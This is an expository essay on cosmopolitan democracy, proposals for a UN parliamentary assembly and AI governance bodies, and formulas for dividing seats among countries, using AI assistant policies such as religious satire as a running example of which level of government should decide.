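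In his 1995 book, he predicts that the sovereign nation-state will in due course "wither away", but in 1997 and 2003 he writes that the model does not call for a reduction of state power as such. These statements are compatible if states lose only their sovereignty. They would still run schools, courts and police forces, but could no longer claim that nobody outside may review what they do.

Held later became more cautious about the design. According to an essay on global political theory, institutions beyond the state are too complex for democratic forms to be applied mechanically, although democratic values can still play an important part there. On that view, a global body might need public reasoning and accountability without looking much like a national parliament.

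### Archibugi's five levels

Archibugi distinguishes local, state, interstate, regional and global levels. He sees the relations between them as more functional than hierarchical, so a global body would do different work from a city council and would not direct it the way a ministry directs its branch offices.

Local democracy in his account includes towns and communities that cooperate across a border because they share problems that cross it. At the state level, democracies serve as laboratories because they already have to decide who counts as a citizen and what rights to grant refugees and immigrants. A good democratic state also conducts its foreign policy by procedures it shares with other states, rather than by rules it sets alone.

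The interstate level consists of organisations in which governments represent their countries. Regional bodies can handle what individual states cannot, and the European Union is the most developed example. Archibugi suggests an organisation that would include local communities as well as governments for the Great Lakes region of central Africa, where loyalties to village, family and ethnic group often matter more than the state. He calls a world parliament a "cardinal institution" at the global level. Protesters and campaigners already speak for humanity at summits, but heads of government can reply that nobody elected them. A parliament would be a way to find out which of their causes most people support.

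Archibugi and Held want reforms at each level to increase nonviolence, political equality and popular control, and they use these as tests of improvement. Archibugi sees democracy as a process without an end, so he prefers to ask how far an institution has come, and by what path, rather than classify it as democratic or undemocratic.

An institution can do well on one test and badly on another. In the UN General Assembly, governments settle matters by voting instead of fighting, and each state has one vote. But Archibugi calculates that states with only 5% of the world's population could form a majority there, so this rule gives individuals very unequal influence. Popular control is also weak, because member states need not be democratic. An AI company that drafts its own rulebook easily passes the test of nonviolence, but outsiders have neither equal influence on the text nor any control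 over those who approve it.

### Three tests for choosing a level

Someone has to decide which of the several levels handles a given question, and Held offers three tests. Extensiveness is the range of people, within and across borders, whom the question significantly affects. Intensity is how heavily it affects them, and therefore how far it justifies action at a higher level. Comparative efficiency concerns whether lower levels could achieve the purpose adequately on their own.

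Archibugi uses a lake bordered by five countries as one example of a problem that no single state can address democratically. The people who depend on the lake live in all five countries, so the question is too extensive for any one of them. It affects a fishing village on the shore much more than a distant capital. No country can keep the water clean while the other four pollute it. The tests therefore favour a joint authority for the lake in which the shore communities have a strong voice, and give no reason to involve a world parliament.

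Held connects this to subsidiarity, the rule that a decision belongs at the lowest level able to make it well. Under his version, the principle of "inclusiveness and subsidiarity", everyone significantly affected by a decision should have an equal opportunity to influence it, directly or through representatives, and the decision should be made as close to those people as possible. Held notes that the same reasoning can favour centralisation. Moving a decision from the capital to a town gives the townspeople more influence over it, but if the decision also affects people in other countries, only a wider body can include them. He assigns housing, sanitation and policing to cities, regions or states, and the environment, world health and economic regulation to institutions that cover wider areas.

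The word "significantly" keeps the principle from giving everyone a say in everything, as Goodin's version of the all-affected principle could. Held doesn't specify a threshold, so what counts as significant is largely a matter of judgment.

Held also does not make clear whether each of his conditions is sufficient or all are necessary. In both 1997 and 2003 he writes that decision-making beyond national territory is appropriate when the people significantly affected form a transnational group, when lower levels cannot manage the matter, and when democratic legitimacy or cosmopolitan principles require a transnational setting. If wide effects were sufficient, almost any rule for a popular AI assistant would be a global matter. The 1997 lecture contains better evidence that all the conditions are necessary. In it, Held says that new institutions would override states only in clearly defined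 spheres, where activities have consequences across borders, effective action requires a regional or global initiative, and democratic legitimacy depends on one too.

### Neither a world state nor a league of democracies

A world state would concentrate final authority and armed force in one institution. Kant feared that such a state, governing everyone without regard to differences of language and religion, would become a graveyard of freedom, and Moya finds the same concern for unity with diversity in Held. Archibugi distinguishes cosmopolitan democracy from a world state, describing it as a set of "voluntary and revocable alliances" in which several bodies share coercive power and courts supervise its use. He would replace the concept of sovereignty with constitutionalism, so that every body, including a sovereign people, must justify its actions to others when their responsibilities overlap.

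In a league of democratic states, each country would choose its government, and the governments would then deal with one another, which gives two levels of representation. Archibugi's model adds a third, at which people act as citizens of the world and can vote differently from their government. This matters for minorities and opposition parties, whose views a national delegation may never express. Archibugi also doubts that having more democracies would be enough. About 120 states had elected governments when he wrote, up from 41 in 1974, yet two democracies, the United States and Britain, had just gone to war in Iraq, in his view against international law. Unlike a league of democracies, his model would admit undemocratic states for a transitional period, because he expects membership to encourage them to change.

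The assembly Held describes in 2003 is harder to distinguish from a league, because it consists of "all democratic states and agencies". Taken literally, this wording would exclude the people of undemocratic countries, who already have the least influence over decisions. The global parliament in the 1995 book avoids that problem only if those people can freely elect their own members.

Critics can argue that the position between a world state and a league is unstable. A global assembly that can force an unwilling state to comply is a world government, and one that can't is a league, because states will obey it only when it suits them. Held is exposed to the first half of this argument because he wants an international force and quotes Hobbes on the uselessness of covenants without the sword. Archibugi is exposed to the second because he wants alliances that members can revoke, and a member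 that can leave whenever it loses a vote is not firmly bound.

Both have a partial answer. An assembly with the final say on a short list of subjects would have much less power than a state, which can take up any subject. It would also lack a state's monopoly of force if national police and courts carried out its decisions. As for revocable membership, Archibugi points out that leaving has disadvantages. He thinks Norway's autonomy is more at risk outside the European Union than Finland's is inside it, because the Union's decisions affect both countries but only Finland takes part in making them. He adds that in the history of liberal states, courts often shaped behaviour before parliaments existed, and sometimes without any power to enforce their rulings.

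These replies show that a stable middle position is possible, but some institution must still have final authority to decide which subjects are on the assembly's list. Held gives this authority to the Boundary Court, and Archibugi gives it to judicial bodies acting under an explicit constitutional mandate. The model therefore needs something like a world constitution, though not a world government.

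### Five AI questions assigned to levels

Held devised his tests for problems such as pollution, finance and disease. The table applies them to AI, and its assignments are not Held's conclusions. The assignments follow the stricter reading, under which a question moves to a higher level only if lower levels cannot manage it.

| Question | Extensiveness | Intensity | Could a lower level manage? | Level |
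|---|---|---|---|---|
| May an assistant help to make biological or chemical weapons? | Potentially everyone | Extreme | No, since one permissive country endangers the others | Global |
| How should it protect children? | Children everywhere, though family norms differ | Severe for abuse, milder for unsuitable topics | In part | Global minimum, with details left to states or regions |
| May it recommend a party in a national election? | Mainly that country's citizens | High for them | Yes, if the state can make the company comply | State |
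| May it write pupils' essays in a school's own application? | Pupils, parents and teachers | Moderate | Yes | Local |
| Should it write religious satire by default? | Worldwide, but unevenly | Slight for most, very high for some | In part | Disputed |

The weapons question is the easiest, because all three tests point to the global level. A pathogen made with an assistant's help in one country could kill people in any other, and a state that banned such help would still be exposed if other states had lax rules. People also disagree least about the right answer to this question, so a democratic assembly would contribute more by making every company observe the value than by choosing it.

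Framework law of the kind Held describes would suit child safety well, because some questions call for a common rule and others can be left to each state. Sexual images of children do grave harm and can circulate anywhere, which supports a common prohibition. Whether an assistant should discuss contraception with a thirteen-year-old depends more on national law and family custom, and a state can decide this for its own territory without endangering children elsewhere.

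In the election case, the body that should choose the rule may be too weak to enforce it. A small country's citizens have the best claim to decide whether an assistant recommends political parties to them, but a large foreign company might ignore their parliament or withdraw from the country. A regional or global body could enforce the national decision without making it.

The tests conflict over religious satire. It looks global by extensiveness, because people everywhere request it and the texts cross borders, but national by comparative efficiency, because a state can legislate for its own territory. Intensity supports both sides. A religious minority that mockery exposes to violence has reason to want a rule suited to local conditions, while a dissident whose government jails blasphemers has strong reason to keep the decision away from that government.

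On the stricter reading, each state could depart from the common default for its own users, as long as it stayed within cosmopolitan law and respected their basic rights. But the assistant would still need a default for countries that had passed no law on the subject, and no single state could legitimately choose it for the rest. By Held's tests, that default is a global question, even though a state's exceptions to it are not, so the worldwide assembly would set it.

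Whether the dissident could get help mocking the clergy would then depend on what those rights include. If freedom of expression covers such help, her government could not switch it off. If believers have a right to protection from ridicule, the government could switch it off, and the assembly might have to refuse such help everywhere. The Boundary Court would have to settle this, because it could not decide how far a state's powers extend without interpreting the rights. Archibugi warns that judges without a democratic mandate may become a "juridical aristocracy", and the danger is considerable here because a ruling on jurisdiction would largely decide a moral dispute that divides the world's people.

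Held would also allow a cross-border referendum when priorities are in dispute. He suggests it might involve a cross-section of the public, the groups most affected, or national legislators. These electorates could easily disagree about satire, and the court, or whoever else called the vote, would have to choose among them.

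## Proposals for a UN parliamentary assembly and a world parliament

Archibugi gives a world parliament a central place in his model, but the main campaign for one, the Campaign for a UN Parliamentary Assembly, wants to start with a much weaker body, a United Nations parliamentary assembly (UNPA). According to the campaign's *What is the difference between the proposed Parliamentary Assembly and a world parliament?*, a UNPA would probably begin with members of national and regional parliaments, who would mostly advise and supervise the UN and its agencies. A world parliament would have directly elected members and could pass laws that bind the whole world.

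The campaign wants a UNPA to work alongside the UN General Assembly, where diplomats represent governments. Archibugi wants opposition parties to have separate representation, and even an advisory UNPA would partly provide this, because parliamentary delegations could include members of those parties.

### From the League of Nations to the present campaign

The Campaign for UN Parliamentary Assembly's *Milestones* begins with the French Revolution, when Anacharsis Cloots called for a world republic with a parliament. After the First World War, the British delegation at Versailles suggested a parliament for the League of Nations, and the League's founders considered a people's assembly for a time. In 1945 Ernest Bevin, the British foreign secretary, urged Parliament to look into the idea of a world assembly directly elected by people everywhere.

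Later advocates often cite *World Peace through World Law* (1958), by the American lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn. However, Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff (2020) point out in *A World Parliamentary Assembly* that Clark and Sohn recommended fairer representation in the existing General Assembly, not a second UN chamber. The General Assembly would then receive limited powers to make law. Clark and Sohn held "no dogmatic views" on how to arrange the representation.

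In 1994 Erskine Childers and Brian Urquhart, both former UN officials, recommended a UN parliamentary assembly in *Renewing the United Nations System*. They suggested that the General Assembly create the assembly as a subsidiary body, which doesn't require amending the UN Charter. Democracy Without Borders coordinates the present campaign, which began in April 2007.

The European Parliament has been the most prominent supporter of a UN parliamentary assembly (UNPA). In June 2005 it called for a UNPA with "genuine rights of information, participation and control", and in July 2018 it asked the EU's governments to press for one. *The parliament of the world?* (Deplano, 2020) describes the assembly proposed in 2018 as a new primary organ of the UN, a status that the General Assembly cannot confer by itself.

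### What the campaign has and has not obtained

By December 2025 more than 1,800 current and former members of parliament from 138 countries had backed the campaign, up from 1,540 in 123 countries in 2018. The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), the global organisation of national parliaments, counts nearly 45,000 sitting parliamentarians, so the supporters would be about 4% of them even if all were still in office. The Pan-African Parliament, the Latin American Parliament and the parliament of Mercosur, the South American trade bloc, have also endorsed a UNPA.

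Governments have done much less. According to IPS's *Lawmakers in Europe Want the UN to Debate a Parliamentary Assembly* (2017), a working group of the Council of the EU, where member governments meet, briefly discussed the idea after the European Parliament asked governments to promote it. The group objected that a UNPA would require an unrealistic change to the UN Charter, that the UN could hardly set one up while some members had no elected parliament, and that it would cost too much.

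The article argues that setting up a UNPA would be legally easier than adding one seat to the Security Council, because the Charter already allows the General Assembly to create subsidiary bodies. This answers the working group's objection for an advisory assembly. The objection would still apply to the campaign's final aim, an assembly that makes binding law, because that would need either a Charter amendment or a new treaty. The article also criticizes the lack of a thorough cost calculation. A *Vancouver Sun* article estimated the cost at $140 million to $280 million a year, though it would depend heavily on whether members sat full-time.

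Individual ministers have been more supportive, including foreign ministers of Malta and Malaysia, and twelve governments sent representatives to a briefing in New York in May 2017. More than 150 civil society groups made a UNPA one of their priorities for the UN's 2024 Summit of the Future, but governments left it out of the Pact for the Future, the agreement they adopted there. The Campaign for a UN Parliamentary Assembly's *Civil society declaration on SDG16 backs a UN parliamentary body* (2026) reports that in June 2026 another group of organisations made a weaker request, asking governments only to consider a parliamentary body. Nineteen years after the campaign's launch, the General Assembly has still not passed a resolution creating a UNPA.

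### How an advisory assembly would become a parliament

Democracy Without Borders' *Campaign for a UN Parliamentary Assembly* describes an incremental approach in which the assembly's rights and powers would expand as it became more democratic. The table combines this with the powers suggested in the Campaign for UN Parliamentary Assembly's *Would a world parliament restrict national sovereignty?*.

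| Stage | Members | Powers |
|---|---|---|
| UNPA at the start | Members of national and regional parliaments | Mostly advice |
| UNPA as it develops | A growing share elected directly | Questioning the Secretary-General; proposing amendments to draft UN resolutions; a share in decisions on UN budgets and top appointments; alerting the Security Council; sending legal questions to the International Court of Justice |
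| World parliament | All elected directly | Binding global law |

The last stage would transform the UN. *A Renewed World Organization for the 21st Century* (Bummel, 2018) proposes combining the General Assembly and a World Parliamentary Assembly into a world legislature with two chambers, one for states and one for citizens. The International Court of Justice would decide whether a state had failed to meet its obligations, and every member would pay 0.75% of its national income towards the budget. Bummel directs Democracy Without Borders, so the proposal is a fair indication of what the campaign hopes its modest first step will lead to.

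Starting small makes a UNPA easier for governments to accept. Lopez-Claros and colleagues expect resistance from large states, especially those with a veto in the Security Council, but think these states would find it hard to see an assembly without effective power as a threat. However, the campaign also leaves it to states to decide when to extend the assembly's powers. If governments agree to a UNPA because it doesn't threaten them, they have a reason to refuse those extensions.

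The campaigner Dieter Heinrich expects the members to overcome this. They would be experienced politicians with access to ministers and the press, and could push for a stronger assembly from the inside. This happened in Europe, where the assembly began in 1958 with 142 national parliamentarians, was first directly elected in 1979 and gradually gained a share in making law.

Other regional parliaments have not developed as quickly. The 2005 protocol that founded the Mercosur parliament provides for direct election, but only Argentina has introduced it, and the member governments have postponed the deadline to 2030. West Africa's ECOWAS parliament is also meant to be directly elected but still consists of national parliamentarians. Only the European and Central American parliaments are fully elected. On this evidence, a UNPA could easily remain in its first stage for decades.

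Richard Falk and Andrew Strauss, two American law professors, rely on elections to give the assembly influence before states grant it any formal power. In earlier work quoted in Strauss and Falk (2024), they argue that an assembly with authority "directly from the global citizenry" could reject the claim that states are bound only by laws they accept. They hope to draw companies and civil society groups into the assembly's democratic processes, because governments need these groups' compliance to stay in power. This might work for a directly elected assembly with a large turnout, but it does not help a UNPA in its first stage, because its members would have won their seats in national elections, mostly on national issues.

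### Laurenti's objections and the Inter-Parliamentary Union's alternative

In 2003 Jeffrey Laurenti, then director of policy studies at the United Nations Association of the USA, argued in the article "An Idea Whose Time Has Not Come" that advocates of a UN parliamentary assembly had not settled who would belong to it, what authority it would have, or whether it could work efficiently.

Laurenti's most serious concern was membership. A UNPA could probably manage without a few small dictatorships, but he thought it could not exclude China, most Arab countries and two thirds of Africa and still expect to oversee UN agencies or take part in treaty negotiations. If it admitted every country, however, some delegates would come from legislatures that approve whatever their rulers want, and they would give their government a second voice at the UN, this time in the name of its people.

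Some advocates reply that the assembly could begin with democracies, as the European Community did with six Western European states. This doesn't answer Laurenti's point, because the Community never claimed to oversee a worldwide organisation. The campaign also argues that membership would give opposition politicians international exposure. That is a better answer, but it applies only where the opposition has seats. If a parliament contains no critics of the clergy, a dissident who criticises them would be represented by a delegate who might well support prosecuting her.

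The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU) has raised a different objection, that a new body is unnecessary. The IPU dates from 1889, has 184 member parliaments and has been a UN observer since 2002. In 2005 its secretary-general, Anders Johnsson, wrote that a parliamentary assembly beside the General Assembly made "little practical or political sense". IPU members have also argued that the IPU already has the necessary experience and that the UN should avoid more bureaucracy.

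Bummel replies in *The case for a UN Parliamentary Assembly and the Inter-Parliamentary Union* that the two bodies would do different work. The IPU is independent of the UN, its members are parliaments, and it mainly helps them carry out global policies that governments have already agreed. A UNPA would be part of the UN, and its members would be individuals who represent the world's citizens and scrutinise the UN. Bummel also accepts a looser UN Parliamentary Network as a practical forerunner.

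He is right that the IPU does not do this job at present. Its delegates answer to the parliaments that send them, and as The Loop's *National legislators in global governance* notes, undemocratic regimes also take part. But his contrast between parliaments and citizens fits the final stage of a UNPA better than the first. A national parliamentarian who sits in a UNPA still answers to her party and voters at home, and she can still vote as they would like even if she is called a representative of the world's citizens.

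### An AI Assembly under a UN convention

All the UNPA powers in the table concern the UN. UNPA members could question the Secretary-General about AI, but the suggested rights would not let them summon a company's chief executive or change the company's rulebook. Closer oversight of the UN can therefore do little about AI values unless the UN first gains some authority over AI.

A proposal published by Democracy Without Borders would create that authority and a parliamentary body to supervise it. The proposal dates from 2023 at the latest, since it calls for a world conference on AI that year. It draws on *Effective, Timely and Global*, a report that Whitfield dates to November 2020. One World Trust's *AI governance quo vadis* credits the report to the Trust and to the AI working group of the World Federalist Movement, which campaigns for a world federation. Whitfield chairs the working group.

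The world conference would appoint a committee to negotiate a UN Framework Convention on AI, and a more detailed protocol would follow. An expert panel would give scientific and policy advice, an AI Global Authority would carry out inspections, including of military systems, and an "AI Assembly" would provide parliamentary oversight and democratic input. The convention could include a clause allowing a UNPA to take over the AI Assembly's role if the UN later established one.

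An assembly attached to a specialised regime has an advantage over a general UNPA, because its members would supervise inspectors with some power over AI developers. But the proposal does not explain how parliaments would choose the members, or what would happen if the assembly and the governments disagreed. With only a right to scrutinise and comment, the assembly could embarrass the authority but not overrule it.

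The UN has since moved towards the expert panel but not the assembly. One World Trust's *AI Global Governance* describes how the Trust and the working group took part in UN consultations on AI in 2023 and 2024, and calls the process far too slow.

### Guerreschi's constituent assembly

In June 2023, in *Harnessing AI Risk*, the campaigner Rufo Guerreschi urged states to meet soon and agree on rules by which people would elect a constituent assembly to design and found new intergovernmental organisations for AI. One of these would build secure systems for communications and for controlling AI. That October, in *Towards an open transnational constitutional convention for AI and digital communications* (2023), he called for a constitutional convention to make AI systems controllable by people and accountable to "humanity, nations and individuals", with decisions divided among levels by subsidiarity.

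Guerreschi had worked out a procedure for such an assembly long before he applied the idea to AI. As Guerreschi (2007), in *A UN-blessed but democratic world constituent assembly?*, explained it to the World Federalist Movement:

1. Perhaps 30 states with at least 20% of the world's people form a caucus in the General Assembly, open to any country.
2. Once 30% of UN members have joined, the caucus lobbies for a resolution creating the constituent assembly.
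3. When it includes half the UN's members and half the world's people, it passes the resolution and, after several more years of discussion, completes the election rules.
4. Countries whose citizens approve the rules in a referendum join the assembly and commit themselves to the treaty it produces.

This plan deals with undemocratic states more carefully than most UNPA proposals. A government could join without holding free national elections, but it would have to protect free speech, private communication and the secret ballot for most of its citizens when they took part in the process. Guerreschi also wanted a religiously, economically and culturally diverse membership, with votes weighted to correct any remaining imbalance.

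Several features make the plan hard to carry out. Countries would have to accept a treaty before anyone had written it, and those that broke it or left within ten years would face severe economic penalties. Half the UN's members might also be too few to pass the resolution, since Lopez-Claros and colleagues think creating even an advisory assembly would require a two-thirds majority of those voting. The 2007 plan allows years for deliberation, but in his October 2023 text he warns that catastrophe could come within a few years. An assembly elected quickly enough to address that danger would have to skip much of the discussion that was supposed to make it legitimate.

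### The UN's AI bodies and the IPU's work

The UN's AI institutions include more countries in the discussion, but they do not make binding decisions. A report by the UN advisory body on AI examined seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries belonged to all of them and 118 belonged to none. At the Summit of the Future in 2024, governments agreed to create an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva in July 2026. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) argued that the UN should lead on AI governance and that the Dialogue should result in action. But the IPU's *Global governance of AI*, a briefing for parliamentarians, describes both bodies as primarily consultative, with no authority to set binding rules for governments or the AI industry.

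The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU) has been trying to give parliaments a larger role in AI governance. In October 2024 its assembly unanimously adopted a resolution on AI, democracy and human rights. The draft, *The impact of artificial intelligence on democracy* (2024), expresses alarm at lobbying by large technology companies, urges parliaments to pass strong laws, and invites the IPU to explore how parliaments could contribute to AI talks at international organisations. It also says that any regulation must respect national sovereignty.

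About 200 parliamentarians, staff and experts met in Kuala Lumpur in November 2025. The IPU's *Global legislators call for AI guardrails* (2025) reports that the parliamentarians called for global red lines on the use of AI, so that technology companies would not hold all the power. An IPU committee followed this up in April 2026 with a motion, *Advancing parliamentary action on artificial intelligence* (2026), which calls on member parliaments to take part in UN work on AI and reports that more than 60 parliaments have taken significant action of their own. In July the IPU took part in the Geneva talks, where panellists argued that parliaments routinely ask who decides, who benefits, who is harmed and who is accountable (IPU, 2026).

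Most of this work concerns national laws or extreme dangers. The IPU's *Extreme risks from AI*, which announces a meeting on AI uses that may be too dangerous to permit, lists offensive cyber capabilities, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation and loss of human control. Parliamentarians from very different countries can agree about these dangers but have found it much harder to say anything definite about contested speech. The 2024 draft urges laws against AI-generated content that spreads hate speech, but it also opposes walling off AI models in ways that would permit censorship. If a government cited the first passage to ban satire of a religion, a dissident prosecuted under the ban could cite the second in defence.

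### Who could decide the satire case

No existing body could decide for the whole world whether an AI assistant should write religious satire by default. The scientific panel could report on how reliably models distinguish mockery of a doctrine from abuse of believers. Delegates to the Global Dialogue could debate the default, and the IPU could pass a resolution on it, but AI companies could ignore the report, the debate and the resolution.

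A UNPA in its first stage would have little more power, and its members might have to show that they could discuss the matter before debating it. The campaign accepts that the assembly would have to respect the Charter's ban on intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state. A government could invoke this ban to block a debate on its blasphemy law. It would have a weaker case against a debate on the default that applies where no country has legislated, because a company sets that default for many countries at once. But the campaign wants global regulation only of what "can and must" be dealt with at that level, and members who think assistants with different defaults could coexist would deny that satire meets that test.

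If a later UNPA gained the right to send legal questions to the International Court of Justice, it could ask whether freedom of expression covers an AI model's help with satire. The court's answer could influence national judges, but the assembly still could not make a company follow it. The AI Assembly could put questions to the AI Global Authority if the convention covered default behaviour as well as safety. Guerreschi's constituent assembly would not rule on satire itself, but it could give the decision to a new organisation, leave it to states or bar both from making it. Believers and dissidents would therefore have good reason to care who was elected to the assembly.

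Only a world parliament, or some new organisation with similar powers, could make a binding decision. Its constitution would have to give it authority over the behaviour of AI assistants, and states would have to enforce its decision against the companies. Under Bummel's model, if a law needed the consent of both chambers, governments that punish blasphemy could vote against a permissive default in the General Assembly even if the elected chamber had approved it. In the elected chamber, the outcome could depend on how seats were divided between large and small countries.

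## How seats and votes would be divided among countries

The founders of a world parliament with an elected chamber would have to decide how many members each country sends to it. The UN General Assembly gives every state one vote, while a national election gives every citizen one. *Composition of the European Parliament* (Pukelsheim, 2024) calls the first principle diplomatic equality and the second democratic equality. A world assembly cannot fully satisfy both, because India has more than 100,000 times as many inhabitants as Tuvalu.

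### Equal states or equal persons

Archibugi pointed out that one vote per state lets states with a small share of the world's people form a majority in the General Assembly. It also leaves the largest countries with very little influence. UNPA Campaign's *How democratic is the General Assembly of the United Nations?* calculates that the ten most populous members have 59% of the world's people but 5.2% of the votes. Given this imbalance, Bummel is not surprised that states do not trust UN bodies to make binding rules.

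Distributing seats strictly by population would remove the imbalance, but roughly seventy countries would be too small to earn a seat by ordinary rounding in an assembly of 800, where each seat would represent about ten million people. The UNPA Campaign rejects pure proportion because it would marginalise most countries. Someone who cares only about the equality of persons could answer that the chamber is supposed to represent people, not countries. A better reason to depart somewhat from proportion is that a small people with its own language, law and religion may have interests that nobody else in the chamber understands, and it cannot explain them there without a member of its own.

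### Degressive proportionality

The European Union's compromise is degressive proportionality, under which larger countries get more seats than smaller ones, but fewer per inhabitant. The European Council (2023) defines it by two conditions. Let *p* be a country's population and *s* the number of seats it is due before rounding to a whole number. Whenever country A has more people than country B:

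- A is due more seats than B, so *s* is larger for A.
- Each of A's members represents more people than each of B's, so *p*/*s* is also larger for A.

Giving every state equal seats fails the first condition. Pure proportion fails the second because population per seat, *p*/*s*, is then the same everywhere. Degressive proportionality allows any formula between these two, so it narrows the choice but does not determine a single formula.

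The condition is tested "before rounding" because rounding to whole seats can break it. *The Allocation Between the EU Member States of the Seats* (Grimmett, Laslier and colleagues, 2011) illustrates this with five countries of similar size. Greece, Belgium, Portugal, the Czech Republic and Hungary can share 105 seats by taking 21 each. If the parliament has 106 seats, the extra one should go to Greece, the largest. But each of Greece's 22 members would then represent about 514,000 people, fewer than the 516,000 for each Belgian member, which breaks the condition because the larger country is better represented per person.

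EU law also limits the European Parliament to 750 members plus its president, and gives each country between 6 and 96 seats. Germany has 96 and Malta has 6. Based on 2026 populations, Germany has about 869,000 inhabitants per member and Malta about 98,000, so a resident of Malta has almost nine times as much representation as a resident of Germany.

### The Cambridge Compromise

Within those limits, governments have settled the numbers by bargaining. In January 2011 a group of mathematicians and a political scientist met in Cambridge, at the European Parliament's request, to find a formula that could replace it. Their recommendation, known as the Cambridge Compromise, works as follows:

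1. Give every country a base of five seats.
2. Divide each country's population by a common number, the divisor, and add the result to the base.
3. Round any fraction up, which guarantees even the smallest country a sixth seat.
4. Reduce any total above 96 to 96.
5. Adjust the divisor until the seats add up to the size of the parliament.

In *The Composition of the European Parliament*, Grimmett, Pukelsheim and colleagues (2017) work through an example in which each country gets five base seats plus its population divided by 846,000, rounded up, with a cap of 96 seats. Austria has 8,711,500 people, which gives a quotient of 10.3. This rounds up to 11, so Austria gets 16 seats. Germany would get just over 102 before rounding, so it is capped at 96. The formula is degressive because the five base seats are a large share of a small country's total and a very small share of a large country's.

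The two parts of the formula have different justifications. In the 2017 briefing, the base seats represent each country's citizens as a whole, and the remaining seats represent citizens as individuals. This is an attractive answer to the conflict between states and persons because it gives something to each while keeping them distinct.

The EU has no permanent method for dividing the European Parliament's seats among countries. Pukelsheim (2024), in *Composition of the European Parliament and degressive representation*, reports that every allocation so far has been an ad hoc decision for one parliamentary term, and reviews three candidates for a permanent method. One of them, which he calls the Power Compromise, gives each country a base number of seats and divides the rest in proportion to population raised to a power below one. It would have moved only seven of the Parliament's 720 seats,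 so the allocation the governments negotiated was already close to the formula's result. The European Council has asked Parliament to propose a permanent method by the end of 2026.

A world assembly could not copy the EU's numbers. Giving each of the UN's 193 members five base seats would take 965 seats, more than an 800-seat chamber has. The base would have to shrink to one or two seats, and the smallest countries would still be far better represented per person than Malta is in the European Parliament.

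### Penrose's square-root law

Another degressive rule is based on each citizen's chance of affecting the result. Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist, introduced this idea of voting power in 1946 with the UN General Assembly in mind. He imagined a two-stage vote in which citizens vote within their country and a delegation then casts all the country's votes for whatever the majority wanted.

Consider the first stage in a country with *n* voters, where *n* is odd and each person is equally likely to vote yes or no. One voter decides the outcome only if the others split evenly. If there are 2*m* others, the probability of an even split is the number of ways to choose *m* yes-voters out of 2*m*, divided by the number of ways in which they could all vote:

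(2*m*)! / (*m*! × *m*! × 2²ᵐ)

Stirling's approximation for large factorials, *m*! ≈ √(2π*m*) × (*m*/e)ᵐ, reduces this to 1/√(π*m*). Since *m* is about half of *n*, the chance that one vote decides the outcome is approximately √(2/(π*n*)). This is about 8% among 101 voters, one in 1,250 among a million and one in 12,500 among a hundred million. When the electorate grows a hundredfold, a voter's chance falls only tenfold.

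At the second stage, the delegation has some chance of deciding the vote in the assembly. A citizen's influence is the product of the two chances. For this influence to be equal everywhere, the delegation's voting power has to grow with the square root of the population, which exactly offsets the decline at the first stage. A country with a hundred times as many people should have ten times the power. If its weight were a hundred times as large, its citizens would have too much influence, because a narrow majority at home would control the entire delegation.

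A delegation's voting weight, meaning its share of the votes, can differ from its power to decide the outcome. For example, a delegation with 51% of the votes has all the power in an assembly that decides by simple majority. *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π* (2011) combines square-root weights with a majority threshold chosen to bring each delegation's power close to its weight.

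One of the two assumptions behind Penrose's result, as *Square root voting in the Council of the European Union* (2007) explains, is that all the members elected from an area cast a joint vote. This fits a council of governments but not a parliament whose members vote individually. Suppose 60% of India's members oppose a permissive AI default on religious satire and 40% support it. In a parliament, the 40% can vote with like-minded members from Brazil or Poland instead of having their votes counted on the other side. Because the national majority doesn't control the country's whole vote, the reason for underweighting large countries disappears, and equal influence for citizens requires seats roughly proportional to population.

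The other assumption is that people vote independently, as if each were tossing a fair coin. Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx (2002), in *The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power*, stress that measures of voting power rest on statistical models of this kind, though they look like pure definitions. Under the coin model, the result in a country with a hundred million voters would almost always fall within a hundredth of a percentage point of 50%, because so many independent tosses cancel out. Real elections in large countries are often decided by several points.

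Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested the model against American and European elections and rejected it. They found that the chance of one vote being decisive falls roughly as 1/*n*, much faster than 1/√*n*. For example, if a country's yes-vote is equally likely to be any share from 0% to 100%, that chance is exactly 1/*n*. Delegations would then need weights proportional to population even if they voted as blocs, and Gelman and colleagues call such weights "basically fair". In a post quoted by *Fair voting weights* (2007), Gelman adds that under the square-root rule, elections in a country nine times larger should be about three times closer. Larger elections are in fact only slightly closer, so he suggests that a power of 0.9 might fit better than Penrose's 0.5.

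Theoretical work has reached a similar result. Kirsch's *On Penrose's Square-root Law and Beyond* focuses on voters who do not decide independently. Maaser and Napel find that a linear rule does better than square-root rules when events shift opinion throughout a constituency at once. Opinion on religious satire probably shifts this way, since people in the same country often share clergy, schools and news, and a single blasphemy trial can change many minds.

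The square root may be a useful compromise between large and small states, but it doesn't give every citizen of the world equal influence in a parliament of individual members. A defender might reply that the coin model is a neutral starting point for questions nobody can foresee, because a constitution should not build in today's patterns of opinion. But if people in the same country had no more in common than strangers, it would be hard to see why an assembly should allot seats by country.

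### Bummel's and Schwartzberg's models

Bummel's plan for a world legislature gives each UN member two seats, usually one for the governing party and one for the main opposition party. This takes up 386 seats. He divides another 414 by population, and rounding brings the total to 796. With the population figures he used in 2018, China would have 10.63% of the members, India 9.25% and the United States 2.63%. The ten most populous countries would together send about a third of the members, and so would the 128 least populous, which hold two thirds of the votes in the General Assembly.

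A study reported in UNPA Campaign's *A democratic world parliament is possible, study concludes* (2009) compared four formulas for dividing seats among countries. They produced assemblies of 675 to 809 members, with at least two per country. Two of the formulas relied mainly on population, while the other two also considered each country's share of the UN budget.

The geographer Joseph Schwartzberg makes money a full part of the calculation. Schwartzberg (2004), in *Revitalizing the United Nations*, proposes that the General Assembly make binding decisions on certain subjects by weighted voting. A country's weight would be

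(*P* + *C* + *M*) / 3

where *P* is its percentage of the population of all UN members, *C* its percentage of contributions to the UN budget and *M* its percentage of the membership, which was 1/191, or 0.524%, for every state at the time. The United States would have had 9.1% of the votes, China 7.7%, Japan 7.3%, India 6.0% and the smallest states 0.17% each. India's weight came almost entirely from its people, and that of the United States mainly from its dues.

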